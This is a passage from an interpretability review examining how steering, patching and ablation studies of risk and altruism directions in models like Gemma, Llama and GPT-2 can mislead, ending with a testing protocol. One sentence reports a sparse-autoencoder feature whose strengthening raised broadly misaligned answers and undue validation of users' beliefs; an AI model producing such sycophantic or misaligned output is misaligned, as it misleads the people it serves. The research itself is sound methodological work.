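Most of the directions passed a steering test, and for several of them steering is the only causal evidence. Only the revised slot-machine study removed a direction from an unsteered model and found that the model's gambling changed.

Studies found much more sharing between tasks when the model rated or described something in the new task than when it played a second game. Zhu and colleagues' method carried over from gambles to ratings of everyday activities, and the fine-tuned vectors carried over from choices to self-descriptions. But only about 7% of the effect carried over between Kocielnik and colleagues' games, and the slot-machine direction made Gemma choose risky investments less often, a reversal that ratings alone would not have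 revealed.

### Steering beyond the normal range

During training, a model's later layers learn to process the activations that text produces. A large push can produce activations unlike any of these, and the layers' response may then be weak evidence of how the model normally chooses. For small pushes, the effect is roughly proportional to the push's strength, but doubling the strength roughly quadruples the deviation from proportionality.

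Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that an intervention in GPT-2 small made an MLP layer produce output outside its normal range. After they patched one direction in the layer, its contribution to the choice between two names separated the two kinds of sentence strongly, and in the opposite way from before.

A strong push can still be informative if the effect already appears at small strengths and grows steadily, because the result at high strength then extends a pattern that holds in the normal range. Researchers can find that range by recording h·v on ordinary prompts. If h·v runs from −4 to 6 on those prompts, a push that takes it to 40 tests the model's behavior far outside its normal range.

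### Different vectors with the same effect

As with the vectors found by fine-tuning, a steering vector that works need not be the one the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the reason in terms of a table J, which lists how strongly each output logit responds to each number in an activation. For a small push:

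change in logits ≈ c·J·v

If J·v₀ = 0, the vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so behaviour can't show which of them is right.

They tested this with vectors for traits such as politeness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the trait scores by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they count as negligible. However, each added vector had a length of 1, while the steering vectors were averages that had not been rescaled. Adding a vector of length 1 to a steering vector of length 10 would change its direction by less than 6 degrees.

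Their comparison of two extraction methods is more convincing. One vector was the usual difference between average activations, and the other was the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors' effects never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that both had very little effect would also give similar results, so the strength of this evidence depends on how far each one moved the scores from the unsteered level.

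The random-direction control shows that an arbitrary vector cannot replace v, but v may still contain a large inert part. Varied prompts help more, because J changes from prompt to prompt. A vector that has no effect on one gamble may affect another, so if a direction gives the right choices on many kinds of gamble, fewer other vectors would produce the same choices. The inert part is harmless to someone who only wants to control the model, but it is a problem for researchers who compare vectors by their angles or infer a meaning from the words the vectors promote.

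### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction can produce the expected answer through a route that the model does not normally use. The smallest example by Makelov and colleagues is a network that returns its input:

x → h = (x, 0, x) → y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output, because h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

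We now run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which leaves out h₃. The activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly because it turns the unused variation in h₁ into a change in h₂.

Removing v can mislead in the same way. Removing it from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. This makes v look necessary, although it plays no part in the network's normal computation.

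Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They searched one MLP layer for the direction whose patching best reversed the model's preference. Patching that direction cut the right name's lead by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer did not cut it at all. When they dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with a reduction of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Anything above 100% means that the wrong name took the lead on average.)

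Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one component can matter without changing the answer alone. The right name led the other by about 3.5 logits on average. Cutting that lead by 46.7% would lower the right name's probability, relative to the other name, from about 97% to 87%, which is a substantial change even though the right name would remain more likely.

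Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good directions. In the toy network, they remove the part of h₃ that has no effect on the output and patch along the rest, which gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. The output is 5 if that vector is scaled back to length 1, and the same is true of what remains of the misleading direction v. The check therefore can't distinguish h₃ from v in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. They base their case on GPT-2, where the components are physically separate.

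In the risk experiments, the vectors trained directly for their effect are the most exposed to this problem, because any route that produces the right answers can satisfy the training objective. Lee and colleagues' betting direction is less exposed because it is a difference between average activations and lies in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider dormant pathways less of a danger. Researchers could check further by finding the part of the betting direction that affects the bet and testing whether activations along that part differ between bold and cautious bets in the unsteered model.

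### Compensation and damage after removal

Removing an important component can make it look unimportant if other components compensate. Suppose a component adds 2 logits to a safe option's lead, and removing it causes a later component to raise its contribution from 0.5 to 2 logits. The lead then falls by only 0.5 logits. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that normally inactive parts of large language models can take over in this way, as Makelov and colleagues recount.

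Removing a feature can also have little effect because the model already holds the same information elsewhere. Munigety removed fifteen name features from GPT-2 with little effect on its answers, but those features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations. The other 69% may also have carried the names. Munigety calls one attention head a backup because its measured effect was negative, but this shows only that the head worked against the right answer. Researchers could test for a backup directly by measuring whether the head's contribution grows after the removal.

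Removal can also impair abilities other than the one being studied. Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing factual recall. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 roughly halved the model's mathematics score, but accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on one recall test and fell by only 3.0 on another. They also trained a probe to predict the next token and removed the neurons it relied on most, which hardly affected the mathematics score.

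These results make it unlikely that the removal simply broke the model. But a factual answer is short, while a solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of tokens. If the removal left each step 99% reliable, the model would complete a 100-step solution without error only 37% of the time. A better control would be a long task that does not require the model to judge its chance of success, such as copying or reformatting a long text.

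### Features depend on the dictionary

A count such as "441 features" depends partly on the sparse-autoencoder dictionary, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well. Dictionaries that differ in size or random seed can divide the same activations into different features. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first slot-machine study used 32,768 features per layer, while *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary eight times as large.

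The examples that researchers use to select features matter too. When Munigety tested GPT-2 on eight new names, the most active features were three others, not any of the ten chosen on the original names. When Munigety reworded the prompt, the chosen features still detected their names perfectly, but removing one lowered the right name's lead by 0.42 logits on average, compared with 0.89 with the original wording.

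Dupre la Tour and Mossing found more features that could steer the behaviour when they chose features by their estimated effect on the output than when they chose those whose activations differed most between two models. The same feature ranked first in two separate case studies. Strengthening it increased broadly misaligned answers by 53% and undue validation of a user's beliefs by 40%. It promoted words such as "outrage" and "screaming", so the researchers named it "provocative". Had they studied only one of the behaviours, they might have named the feature after it. A feature found in a slot-machine experiment and labelled "risk" could be equally broad.

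Researchers can still use sparse autoencoders to find candidate features. They can repeat the search with a second dictionary and check whether the two sets of features add up to similar directions with similar effects.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Tracing a network's connections can yield more than one explanation of its behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed.

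Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not single out one explanation. The researchers tried two ways of building XOR from simpler logical steps and found both in the same network, in 159 different placements that all passed their patching tests perfectly.

A network with nine neurons and four possible inputs is much simpler than a language model, and many of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, which is some evidence that harder demands reduce the ambiguity. But larger networks had more explanations. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but say that someone would have to show why.

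Different circuits can also produce the same choices between gambles. One circuit could calculate an option's expected value and subtract 0.005 times its variance. Another could apply the utility function −e^(−0.01x) to each outcome and average the results, without computing the variance. If payoffs follow a normal distribution, the two circuits make identical choices. Those choices therefore can't show whether a model has a variable for spread, which the second circuit may lack.

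### Whether reliable control is enough

One response is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and change behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view and note that Wu and colleagues defended their patching method partly on these grounds. The view has considerable merit. A company that wants its model to place smaller bets needs a direction that reliably reduces bet size, and it may not care whether another direction would do the same.

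But dependable control has to work across tasks. An operator who had seen only the slot machine results for Lee and colleagues' direction might have reduced it to make Gemma more cautious in general, and would have made it choose riskier investments. Testing many tasks can reveal such failures. Tracing the computation can too, because it shows which inputs the direction responds to and so where it is likely to stop working.

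The two positions conflict less if each finding is given a name that matches the evidence. For example, researchers can report "a direction that raises Gemma's bets on a slot machine", which is a useful finding even if they haven't identified a circuit. The word "circuit" implies that they know the steps between the stated odds and the choice, so it is best kept for computations they have traced from one to the other. By this standard, researchers have not found a risk circuit in any of the experiments in the tables.

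### Two examples of staged testing

Munigety proposes five stages: state the hypothesis and the measure of success, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, test them again under changed conditions, and measure how well they work in use. The order matters because each stage can overturn the findings of the one before. In the GPT-2 experiment, features that looked decisive had modest effects when removed, and those effects shrank when the wording changed. Rewording reduced the effects of the attention heads found by patching much less. The most important head restored 102% of the difference between matched prompts in the original wording and 96% after rewording.

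Munigety also reports that the most selective features had the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, that correlation is not statistically significant at the 5% level, but it is still a reason not to rank features by selectivity alone.

The study by Zhang and colleagues is closer to a risk experiment. In the Dictator Game, a player divides $100 with a stranger who has no say. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B two prompts that differed in a single word. On average, it gave away 49.1% as a "generous" decision maker, 22.1% as a "selfish" one, and 46.4% with neither word. They calculated these averages from the probabilities of the possible answers, which avoids the sampling noise of the first slot-machine study.

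They kept only features whose difference between the two prompts in a pair had the same sign across nine pairs, which used different sums and wordings, and then took the 2,048 with the largest differences. They sorted these features by their activity on other tests. One group of 328 was relatively more active on multi-step reasoning, and another of 327 on quick judgements such as whether a review is positive.

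Replacing the reasoning group's activations in the generous prompt with those from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the prompts. The same swap lowered giving by 1.0 point for the quick-judgement group and by 0.6 for a random group of the same size, drawn from the unclassified candidates. The random group controls for the number of features changed but perhaps not for the size of the change, since its features may differ less between the two prompts.

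The researchers combined the two classified groups into a steering vector and tested it in other games. In the Trust Game, one player can send money to another, who receives three times the amount and may return some of it. Llama sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. The vector also had the expected effects in the other social games.

As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three arithmetic puzzles, and its answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one right answer, so steering may affect these answers less than it would affect a more open-ended choice. Some of the features also promote words such as "zero" or "50", which are possible answers in the Dictator Game. A vector that made certain numbers more likely could therefore appear to make the model more generous.

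A task already in the paper could serve as a better placebo. The model divides $100 between a safe asset and a risky one that doubles or loses everything with equal probability. If it invests x dollars in the risky asset, its expected total is always (100 − x) + 0.5 × 2x = $100, and the standard deviation is x. The model can choose any number in that range, and no other player is involved, so generosity can't influence the choice. Zhang and colleagues steered the model on this task, but they show the results only as plotted distributions, without effect sizes.

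The same task would suit a study of risk, because it varies spread while holding expected value constant. Researchers could replace "generous" and "selfish" with "bold" and "cautious" and keep the rest of the procedure. They would also need to remove the features under the neutral prompt, a test that the altruism study lacks. Patching between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts shows how a word in the prompt changes giving, but not why Llama gives 46.4% without that word.

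Zhang and colleagues also say they have not mapped how their features interact, so they have identified a set of influential features rather than a circuit.

### A protocol for a strong claim

An experiment that followed these steps could support a much stronger claim about risk than any in the tables.

1. Vary the spread of the options while holding expected value constant, and vary the largest prize separately. In some prompts, list past payoffs instead of stating the odds.
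2. Swap the order and labels of the options. In half the trials, make "accept" the cautious answer, for example by offering insurance.
3. Choose the direction, layers and strengths on one set of gambles. Before testing the others, write down the expected sign of every effect, including the tasks where there should be none.
4. Patch between matched prompts, and keep any added push within the range of h·v on ordinary gambles.
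5. Compare the result with at least 100 random vectors of the same length, and search for the best layers for each of them too. With 100 vectors the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.
6. Remove the direction from the unsteered model by replacing its component with the average. Compare this with removing directions that account for as much of the activation. The model should still prefer a sure $80 to a sure $30, and later components should not have changed to make up for the loss.
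7. Repeat the search with another dictionary or another training run, and test whatever the results share.
8. Test the direction in a second game that measures play, and in a task that asks for a number but involves no risk.

To claim a circuit, researchers would also have to trace the path from the tokens that state the odds to the answer, and show that this path is both sufficient and necessary for the choice. They should then look for gambles to which the candidate circuits assign different values. For example, the two circuits that give the same values for normally distributed payoffs give different values for a 10% chance of $500. The circuit that subtracts variance values this gamble at −$62.50, so a model using it would refuse the gamble even for free. The circuit that averages utilities values it at about $10.46, so a model using that one would choose the gamble over a sure $5.
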